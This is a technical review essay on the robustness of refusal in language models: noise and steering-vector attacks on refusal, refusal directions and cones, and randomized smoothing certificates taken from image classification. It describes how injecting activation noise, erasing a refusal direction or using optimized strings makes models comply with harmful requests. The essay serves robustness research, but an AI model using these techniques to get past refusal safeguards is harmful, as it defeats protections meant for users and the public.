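The February 2026 version gives two different counts of the features that broke at least five requests. The text has 353 of 1,000, and a figure caption has 668.

The 668 is almost certainly left over from the first version, which gives that number in both the text and the caption. The first version also reports that the strongest feature broke 49 requests, compared with 35 in the revised experiments. The counts for random vectors also fell, from 830 to 387 for the Llama models and from 706 to 313 for Qwen2.5-7B. The figure of 353 features is close to the 387 random vectors, which fits the word "comparable", whereas 668 would make features far more dangerous than random directions.

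Both counts are less alarming than they may sound. A vector with a 4.6% chance of breaking each request will break 4.6 out of 100 on average, so about half of such vectors would break five or more by chance. Because the threshold of five is close to this average, small changes in the dose can change the count a lot.

### A vector that breaks one request rarely breaks the next

Korznikov and colleagues also used the table of vectors and requests to test whether the same vectors work across categories. They took the vectors that broke at least one request in one category and measured how often they broke a random request in another. This rate rarely exceeded the second category's ordinary compliance rate, for random vectors in either model or for features. It would have been far higher if a few vectors were effective across categories. Features transferred poorly even within a single category.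 The only pattern they noticed was that features able to break the most resistant categories were slightly more likely to break the easier ones.

The vectors aren't all equally strong, however, and some evidently have very little effect on any request. If every vector in the first version had broken each request with the same probability of 17%, each would have broken about 17 requests, give or take 4, and practically all 1,000 vectors would have broken at least five. Only 830 did. For Qwen2.5-7B, where the probability was 10%, about 976 equally strong vectors would have broken at least five, but only 706 did.

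This is compatible with weak transfer. If the 170 weak Llama vectors broke four requests each and the other 830 broke about 20 each, learning that a vector had broken one request would raise its chance of breaking another from 17% to only about 18%. Differences among the 830 would raise it further, but probably not by much, judging from the heatmaps that Korznikov and colleagues plot.

Weak transfer between requests makes steering vectors hard to screen. If a developer tests a vector on 20 harmful requests and the model refuses all of them, that is little evidence that it will refuse another. Weak transfer also fits poorly with any account in which a single flat boundary, shared by all requests, separates refusal from compliance.

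### Fresh noise at one layer after another

In a June 2025 study, Gu and colleagues varied the layer instead of the vector. They ran each of the first 100 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, once per layer, adding noise only at that layer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so it needed 2,800 runs. The total across 12 models was 43,200.

The noise starts as a draw δ from a standard Gaussian. Before adding it, they convert it to

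δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) × (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a vector's coordinates. This rescaling fixes the relative dose at 1. The result isn't perfectly isotropic, because giving the noise the activation's mean shifts every coordinate by the same amount, but the shift is small whenever μ(h) is close to zero.

Skipping the conversion affected some models far more than others. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the average perplexity of the noised replies was more than 600,000 without it and about 700 with it. The Qwen models were barely affected, probably because the same raw noise was many times longer than a typical activation in Llama but not in Qwen. Using a relative dose solves this problem.

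Gu and colleagues add noise only at the position from which the model predicts the next token, and they draw new noise at each step. The model can therefore still attend to clean activations for nearly all of the prompt. Korznikov and colleagues add their vector to the tokens of the prompt, so their model might comply partly because the vector distorts its representation of the request.

Success rates increase as the model generates more tokens, and so does the difference between its next-token probabilities with and without noise. Gu and colleagues attribute this to noise accumulating step by step. Some of the growth would occur even if noise did not accumulate, because once the replies with and without noise differ by a few words, the model is continuing two different texts.

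They report two success rates for each model:

| Model | Layers | Succeeds at the worst single layer | Succeeds at some layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 28 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruct | 28 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 32 | 0.41 | 0.96 |

The instruct models are instruction-tuned versions of the base models, and without noise they almost never complied. Noise brought them much closer to the base models, especially in the last column. Gu and colleagues conclude that alignment training left the internal representations fragile, and they then developed a training method to counter this fragility.

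### What a maximum over layers does

The last column makes refusal look more fragile than it is, because each request gets 28 or 32 separate runs. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of L runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p = 0.10 and L = 28, a model that refuses in nine out of ten runs at every layer would score 1 − 0.9²⁸ ≈ 95%.

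If successes at different layers were independent, low rates at most layers would be enough to produce the observed totals. For the instruct version of Qwen, 45% at the worst layer and just under 6% at each of the other 27 would give 0.89. For Llama, 41% at the worst layer and a little over 8% at each of the other 31 would give 0.96. The actual rates at the other layers are probably higher, because Gu and colleagues found that the same requests tend to break at many layers, and repeated successes on one request count only once toward the total.

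The judge's errors also accumulate across layers. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 replies from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which is better than GPT-4 (62) and DeepSeek-v3 (69) but still not very good. It evidently doesn't mistake many ordinary refusals for harmful replies, because the instruct models scored near zero without noise. But it may do worse on the odd text that noise produces. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe noised replies, independently at each layer, a 28-layer model that never complied would still be counted as complying with 76% of requests at one or more layers.

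The rate at the worst single layer is a better measure, because each request is tried only once at that layer. But it is still biased upward, because the layer was picked for having the highest rate. With 100 requests, the measured rate for a layer whose true rate is 35% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the highest of about 30 such rates would be around 10 points too high by chance. Gu and colleagues could have avoided this bias by choosing the layer on one set of requests and measuring its rate on another.

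Repeating the test with different random seeds indicates how uncertain the results are. For the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the worst-layer rate was 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65 with three seeds, while the some-layer rate stayed between 0.92 and 0.98. Gu and colleagues call the second measure highly stable, but a rate so close to 1 has little room to vary, so its stability is not a strong reason to prefer it.

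The gap between 0.42 and 0.65 is over three standard errors if the 100 requests are independent, so something besides the requests must vary with the seed. Resetting the seed may have given many requests the same noise, which would make the 100 results at a layer depend heavily on a few draws. The seed used for the main results gave the lowest of the three worst-layer rates, so 0.41 may well be an underestimate for that measure.

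Their results do support the finding about depth. The most vulnerable layer was 17 of 32 in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 9 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, measured on held-out cases where noise had already broken the model's refusal. In both Llama models, the neighbouring layers were about as vulnerable as the worst one, so the weakness spans a range of layers.

### From 4.6% to 41% in the same model

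Both studies tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that refused nearly everything without noise, but one reports a compliance rate of 4.6% and the other 41%. Differences in dose (0.75 against 1) and choice of layer explain part of the gap. If success at one layer doesn't make success at another less likely, the rate that Gu and colleagues measured must be between about 8% and 41% when averaged over all 32 layers.

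The judges' standards probably matter as well. Korznikov and colleagues instruct theirs to mark a reply as safe if it agrees to help but contains nothing harmful. Gu and colleagues give shorter instructions without that rule. Their example of a noised reply is one sentence that announces harmful instructions without supplying any, so a judge following Korznikov and colleagues' rule would mark it as safe.

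Gu and colleagues also didn't measure what their noise did to the models' other abilities. The perplexity of the Qwen instruct model's replies rose from 4.0 to 7.8, which suggests moderate damage. For Llama it fell from 886 to 702, but averages that high for a model's own writing probably reflect a few extreme replies and are hard to interpret. Without an accuracy test under the same noise, we can't conclude from the 41% that refusal fails while the rest of the model keeps working. The smaller 4.6% result does have such a test.

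## What noise reveals about the nearest error of an image classifier

It is easy to measure how often random noise makes an image classifier err, but much harder to find the shortest perturbation that does, because the search has to cover every direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers showed when the error rate under noise can substitute for that search and when it can't.

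An image classifier takes an image x, which is a vector of d numbers (one for each colour channel of each pixel), and returns a label. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and images usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. An error here is a perturbed image that gets the wrong label, assuming the perturbation hasn't changed what the picture shows. The mathematics doesn't depend on x being an image, so it also applies to the function f that assigns "refuse" or "comply" to a hidden activation.

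### When the boundary is flat

Suppose that the boundary near x is a hyperplane at distance m, and that every point beyond it is an error. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from x straight at the hyperplane. A noisy copy x + ε is an error only if the noise moves it more than m along u. As before, that movement is normal with standard deviation σ, so

P(error) = P(u·ε > m) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The dimension has dropped out. A margin of σ gives errors in 16% of noisy copies, a margin of 2σ in 2.3%, and a margin of 5σ in about three per ten million.

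Solving for the margin, which is the distance from the image to the nearest error, gives m = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through a case with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which gives a margin of 0.23. A typical noise vector at CIFAR-10's image size has a length of 5.54, so a typical noisy copy is 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically have a length of only 0.17, which is less than the margin.

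The error rate also changes sharply with σ. Halving σ to 0.05 in this example cuts the error rate from 1% to about two in a million, although the distance to the nearest error stays the same. Large margins therefore require almost perfect accuracy under noise. Ford and colleagues calculate that a margin above 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ even at σ = 0.6.

### Random directions and the √d law

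Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had earlier studied how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. If the image can move either way along a random unit vector v, a flat boundary is m/|u·v| away, where m is the margin and u is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. In d dimensions |u·v| is typically about 1/√d, so the distance is about √d × m, which is 55 times the margin for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for ImageNet.

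The distance to the boundary varies widely with direction. It is more than 1.48√d × m along half of all directions, and more than 16√d × m along one in twenty, because those directions run nearly parallel to the boundary. The average over directions is infinite, so only medians make sense here. These figures agree with the flip-probability formula. Noise with σ = 1.48m crosses the boundary in 25% of draws, and reversing the noise crosses it in another 25%, which together account for half of all directions.

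Fawzi and colleagues also covered cases between random and worst-case noise. Pick k random directions and search for the shortest damaging perturbation that combines them. The part of u that lies in this k-dimensional subspace has length about √(k/d), so the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about

√(d/k) × m.

This estimate reduces to the √d law when k = 1 and to the margin itself when k = d. Because of the square root, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the worst-case one. For k above a few hundred, the estimate is accurate for nearly every choice of subspace.

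Real boundaries curve, so the proof needs a limit on how much. At each point on the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. They measure curvature by the smallest radius r among these balls. Reaching the boundary along a typical random direction means traveling about √d × m, almost all of it sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius r curves away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2r), which here is dm²/(2r). For this to be small compared with m, r must be much larger than dm/2, so the required radius grows with the dimension d.

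Their theorem requires the radius r to be at least 5(d/k) times the margin m, multiplied by a constant that is never below 1 and is large when k is 1. For a single random direction at ImageNet's size, the radius must be at least 750,000 margins. Measuring the curvature of a surface in so many dimensions is hard, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary. The slices looked nearly flat except where the regions of three labels met. The curvature estimated from some slices satisfied the condition for k = d/1000, which is still about 150 directions for ImageNet.

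They then tested the law on four networks, with 1,000 images each. They divided the distance to an error within a random subspace by the distance in the full space, and multiplied by √(k/d). If the law holds, the result should be 1. The average was between 1.00 and 1.01 at k = d/4, and between 1.04 and 1.10 at k = d/100. Individual results varied most for LeNet, a small network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the average at k = d/100 was 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.34. But the random subspace has only about 8 dimensions in that case, and even a perfectly flat boundary would give an average of about 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.32. The scatter therefore comes from the choice of subspace and isn't evidence that the boundary is curved.

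This supports the law well down to k = d/100, with two reservations. First, a search algorithm found both distances, so each is an upper bound on the true distance, though the errors may partly cancel in the ratio. Second, the averages don't extend to single random directions, the case closest to adding one noise vector.

More recent measurements give similar but inconclusive evidence. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates how much boundary there is near the data from the share of random points that lie very close to the boundary. More accurate convolutional networks, the standard type for images, had less boundary. The relation was less stable in fully connected networks. Having less boundary suggests that the boundary is smoother, but it isn't a measurement of flatness.

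### A bound that needs no flat boundary

Ford and colleagues asked what an error rate implies when the boundary's shape is unknown. Their answer uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits its first proof to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. In the older isoperimetric problem, the shape with the shortest perimeter for a given area is a disc. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy point lands in a set. Among sets of a given probability, half-spaces (everything on one side of a hyperplane) grow least when we add every point within a distance t of them.

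Let E be the set of all errors, and μ the share of noisy copies that land in it. The inequality guarantees that the share of noisy copies within distance t of E is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

Setting t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes this Φ(0), or one half, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies are within about 0.23 of an error, although 99% of them have the right label. This limit on the distance holds for every classifier in every dimension, and the only way to raise it is to reduce the error rate under noise.

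The 0.23 equals the flat-boundary margin, but it is a distance from a noisy copy, and the noisy copies are 5.54 from the clean image. The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to its nearest error.

### Errors beyond a distant shell

A classifier could label every point within 5.71 of the clean image correctly and every point farther away incorrectly. The noise vectors' lengths average 5.54, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so 1% of them are longer than 5.71. The error rate is again 1%, but the nearest error is 5.71 from the clean image, about 25 times as far as the flat-boundary formula predicts. The isoperimetric bound still holds, because a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from the nearest error.

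The formula can also fail the other way. Suppose the only errors lie in a ball of radius 1 whose surface comes within 0.01 of the clean image. In 3,072 dimensions, noise almost never lands in the ball. Small noise rarely moves the image far enough toward the ball, and larger noise moves it too far in other directions. Even at the most favourable σ, fewer than one noisy copy in 100 trillion would be an error.

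An error rate at one noise level therefore still gives only an upper bound on the margin, roughly the length of the noise.

Measuring at a second noise level helps distinguish the shell from a flat boundary, but neither level reveals the ball. If σ rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the error rate for a flat boundary rises from 1% to 1.7%. For the shell, it rises to nearly 100%, because almost every noise vector is now longer than 5.71.

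### Evidence from clean images

The theorem doesn't cover the clean image, so Ford and colleagues directly measured the distance from it to the nearest error. For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error while staying within a set distance of the image. If the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the clean image.

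Most images came out close to that prediction, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained in the ordinary way and for networks trained on noisy images. The largest departures came from a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, meaning small perturbations chosen to fool it. Its nearest errors tended to be farther away than predicted. (Some of that gap could come from failed searches, since the method finds an error without proving that no closer one exists.)

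The formula can work well on individual images, but it can also mislead. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors in 1.7% of copies, which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.106. The search found an error at 0.12. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The formula predicts a poodle error at about 0.25, again close to the 0.189 that the search found. But when the search could end at any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, the classifier would have labeled 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Either the noise did produce many indri labels or that part of the boundary is far from flat. In both cases, the rate of poodle errors did not predict the distance to the indri error.

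Ford and colleagues also found that, for all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the isoperimetric limit, the largest value the isoperimetric inequality allows. This is limited evidence of a flat boundary, because even the shell reaches 71% of the limit.

Training on noise and training on adversarial examples each increased both the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training had a larger effect on the distance. Networks trained either way still made errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

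The connection makes noise a useful check on proposed defences. Several published defences had appeared to work because they made gradients vanish, so attacks that follow the gradient failed. Ford and colleagues tested these defences in Gaussian noise, which uses no gradient, and saw no improvement.

However, a network trained on adversarial examples from MNIST resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did worse in noise. At σ = 0.3, its accuracy was about 78%, compared with about 97% for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes and makes the boundary far from flat. The agreement between noise robustness and worst-case robustness therefore has to be checked for each new kind of network.

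A classifier with no errors on ordinary test images can still have errors near those images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that, for some problems, this follows from the geometry of the data alone.

### The smoothed classifier

Since the nearest error of a large network is so hard to locate, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier for which they could prove a minimum distance. Starting from any base classifier f, they define the smoothed classifier g by

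g(x) = the label that f returns most often for x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f returns A for a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

This is the certified radius, and it holds even against an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits what we know. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know that f returns A on a share p of the original cloud, and nothing more. To lose as much of A as possible in the shift, f should return A at points that the shift makes rarer and B at points that it makes more common. The density of the shifted cloud at a point z, divided by the original density there, is

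exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore returns A on the near side of a hyperplane perpendicular to δ, and B on the far side. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this step rigorous.)

A flat boundary is thus the worst case, and the flip-probability formula finishes the argument. A share 1 − p of the cloud lies beyond the hyperplane, so the hyperplane is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ towards it leaves a margin of σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖, and the probability of A becomes

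Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The probability of A stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p gives A at least as high a probability under the same shift δ.

Because the error rate μ is 1 − p, R equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which has already come up twice. But R is a guarantee about the smoothed classifier g and doesn't bound the margin of f. In the shell example, f makes no error within 5.71 of the image. g changes its answer at about 1.36, where half of the noisy copies fall outside the shell, and R is only 0.23. In the small-ball example, f has an error 0.01 away, but g keeps its answer there because f classifies most of the noisy copies correctly.

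Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone. For a particular f, though, the true radius can be much larger. Suppose f returns B only in a flat band centred on x, and the band holds 49% of the noisy copies. Moving x in any direction can't increase B's share, so g never changes its answer. The certified radius is still only 0.025σ, because p is 0.51.

With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen et al., 2025) applies this to cases where only some errors matter, such as labelling a malignant tumour benign. It sets p_B to the probability of the most likely harmful label and ignores the other wrong labels, so the radius stays the same or grows. With only two labels, the radius stays the same because there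 are no other wrong labels to ignore.

### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. They use fresh copies because reusing the first 100 would tend to inflate the winning label's count. From the count they compute a lower confidence bound on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true p. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula for R. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

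If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image get the label "panda" at σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p is 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so R = 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15. If we knew p was exactly 0.99, R would be 1.16, so estimating p from samples lowers R only slightly. With only 1,000 copies and the same 99% share, the bound falls to 0.976 and R to 0.99.

The number of samples also sets a ceiling. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), which gives these maximum radii:

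| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Beyond a few thousand noisy copies, testing ten times as many adds little. Similarly, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual only slightly reduces certified radius or accuracy. This saving is important for models that write text, because they must generate a whole reply for each noisy copy.

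Predicting with g takes much less time than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image but 0.15 seconds to predict its label from 100 noisy copies. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close. At σ = 0.25 it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000, and g would have mislabelled most of the 12% anyway. An attacker can exploit this rule, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R can make the vote close enough to force an abstention, even though it can't change g's answer.

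### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that get the correct label with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images, training a separate network on noisy images for each σ:

| σ | Accuracy, unperturbed | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
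| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros appear because the number of noise samples limits how large a radius can be certified. At σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.95, however consistently the network classifies noisy copies of an image. More noise raises the limit but obscures more of the image, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet. Earlier smoothing guarantees came from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random computation can reveal about any one input, and they gave smaller radii. A recent comparison suggests the difference is large. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) trained two small CIFAR-10 networks with about 81% accuracy each. At a radius of 0.05, the network with Gaussian smoothing has a certified accuracy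 of 75.75%, while the one certified through differential privacy has 51.65%. The networks also use different noise, so the difference in proof methods may not explain the whole gap.

The same paper warns that certified accuracy can be misleading on its own. A classifier that always returns the same label has an unlimited certified radius on every image, and it is correct on every image with that label.

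Better base classifiers have since improved on the 2019 results. An ordinary network does badly on noisy images because it wasn't trained on them. Denoised smoothing removes the noise before classifying the image. The certificate remains valid because the proof makes no assumption about f, so the denoising step can count as part of f. The denoiser is now usually a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) pairs one with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet images and needs no training on noise.

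Cleaned images differ from the originals, and the difference grows with σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) train the classifier on the cleaner's most damaging errors and report the best certified accuracy yet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Another improvement is to choose σ separately for each image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the σ giving the largest radius varies a lot between images. Varying σ would normally break the proof, because an attacker's perturbation could change the choice, but they show that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee that, they smooth the network that picks σ, certify its choice, and take the smaller of that choice's radius and the classifier's. On ImageNet, this raised certified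 accuracy by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% in relative terms at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so a 17.1% gain would turn 40% into about 47%.

### What high dimension costs

Smoothing requires the classifier to answer correctly at a much greater distance than it certifies. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that the noise has length σ√d, while the certified radius is about 4σ at best. In the panda example, the noise vectors are 194 long and the certified radius R is 1.15, so the classifier has to handle random noise about 170 times as long as the longest adversarial perturbation the certificate covers.

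Within a radius of 1.15, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or every pixel slightly. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A perturbation of length 1.15 spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in the image changes each by less than one level.

Even so, the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) doesn't contain d, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. When a 56 × 56 image is enlarged to 224 × 224, each original pixel becomes a block of 16. Averaging over each block cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large for the same p, which makes R four times as large. But a perturbation that changes every pixel by a given amount is also four times as long in the larger image, so the guarantee is the same when measured in brightness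 levels per pixel.

The limits are stricter if we measure a perturbation by its largest change to any one pixel. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies a wide class of noise distributions that treat each coordinate independently. The largest per-pixel change that any of them can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Gaussian noise already does about as well as possible, so switching to another distribution in that class won't help much.

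*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the radius, measured in ordinary length, for any symmetric noise. The radius is less than 5/√d times a factor that is roughly the distance within which a share p of the noise falls. For Gaussian noise, this distance grows like σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and the bound is about 5σ in any dimension. The bound therefore supports the claim that the radius must shrink with dimension only if σ also has to shrink.

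If the region where f gives the right answer is a ball of radius r around x, σ must stay below about r/√d, or most noisy inputs will land outside the ball. The largest certifiable radius then also falls as 1/√d. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calculates an example in 30 dimensions where the certified radius disappears once σ reaches 0.184, which matches the limit for a ball of radius 1. High dimension forces σ to shrink mainly when the region of correct answers is closed off on all sides, not when it extends without limit in most directions, like one side of a hyperplane.

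These limits apply to certificates that use only p. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes how extra information about f, such as how p changes as x moves, can give larger radii. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a survey, singles out double sampling, which also measures f under a second noise distribution. The shell shows why a second measurement can help. At σ = 0.10, the shell has the same error rate as a hyperplane only 0.23 away, so a certificate based on that rate alone has to allow for the hyperplane. At σ = 0.09, the hyperplane would still cause errors in 0.5% of noisy copies, while the shell would cause practically none.

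## The refusal direction and whether a flat boundary explains the failures

For an image classifier with a flat boundary, the distance to the nearest error can be calculated from the error rate under noise. If the refusal boundary were also flat, the same formula would convert a model's compliance rate under noise into a distance to the refusal boundary. There is some reason to expect a flat boundary, because a single direction in activation space seems to control refusal in many chat models, and the simplest corresponding boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction.

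### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests at many layers, and kept the difference vector that best controlled refusal on held-out requests. Erasing the activations' component along this vector made the models answer requests they had refused, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and replied that yoga could be dangerous.

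Erasing the direction affected some models much more than others. On 159 HarmBench requests, with each model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), it raised compliance from 7–10% to 78–84% in three Qwen models, but from almost nothing to only 4–23% in three Llama-2 models. Without the system prompt, compliance in the Llama-2 models reached 61–80% after the direction was erased. Something besides the direction evidently helps Llama-2 refuse when the system prompt is present.

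Other abilities barely changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and grade-school mathematics stayed within 1.5 points of normal. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions resemble requests that models refuse.

The direction also tracks refusal when nobody edits the activations. In Qwen 1.8B, a string optimized to make the model comply lowered the activations' component along the direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left it high. (That was one string and one model.)

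Arditi and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and leave open what the direction represents, which could be refusal, harm or danger. Their result also leaves the shape of the boundary open, because erasing or adding a vector tests the boundary at only a few points along a single line through each activation. A hyperplane would explain the effects of both erasing and adding the vector, but so would a strongly curved surface that crossed each line between the tested points.

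### Cones of directions

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They looked for cones, which are sets of perpendicular vectors that control refusal both individually and in any mixture with non-negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As a cone's dimension grew, its weakest directions got worse at controlling refusal, more quickly in small models than in large ones.

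A flat boundary has cones too, so finding them is not evidence against one. Let u be the hyperplane's unit normal vector. Any push with a positive component along u crosses the hyperplane if it is long enough. Five mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with u, so a push along any one of them needs to be only 2.2 times the margin to cross. Every non-negative mixture of them does at least as well. With N vectors, the cosine at the cone's edges is at best 1/√N, so the worst directions should weaken as the cone's dimension grows, as the experiments found.

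Wollschläger and colleagues have a better argument for separate mechanisms. They found that erasing one refusal direction can weaken another in later layers even when the two are perpendicular, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore searched for directions that could each be erased without changing how strongly the others were expressed at any layer, and found several that still affected refusal. Each new direction worked less well than the last. They optimized all of them towards the same target replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they look.

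Distinct directions can also act through mostly the same internal connections. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, built refusal vectors by three methods, and the vectors' pairwise cosines were only 0.10–0.42. Yet the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, and one vector's set could stand in for another's. A random set of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. We would expect roughly this if each vector were a poor estimate of a single underlying normal, u. Three vectors that each had a cosine of 0.5 with u, and were otherwise unrelated, would have cosines of 0.25 with one another.

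### How many dimensions refusal takes

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions needed to both induce and suppress it, with little gain from adding more. Only coherent responses counted.

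One dimension was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests in both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Different ways of extracting the direction gave distinct vectors with comparable control over refusal. Refusals were much harder to suppress when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even with five dimensions, the most tested, Llama kept refusing and Qwen's text became incoherent. Directions taken from safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals.

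The study is small, with 50 queries per condition, and a failure to suppress a behaviour may only mean that the extraction method missed the right directions. Still, the result may explain why Llama-2's refusals are harder to remove when it has its system prompt. If a refusal depends partly on an instruction that the model can attend to at every token, erasing one direction won't remove everything that causes it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found something similar in models that reason in writing before they answer, where changing the activations had less effect when the written reasoning stayed fixed.

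Refusals also differ by subject. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. At the strengths they report, the models refused most benign requests as well.

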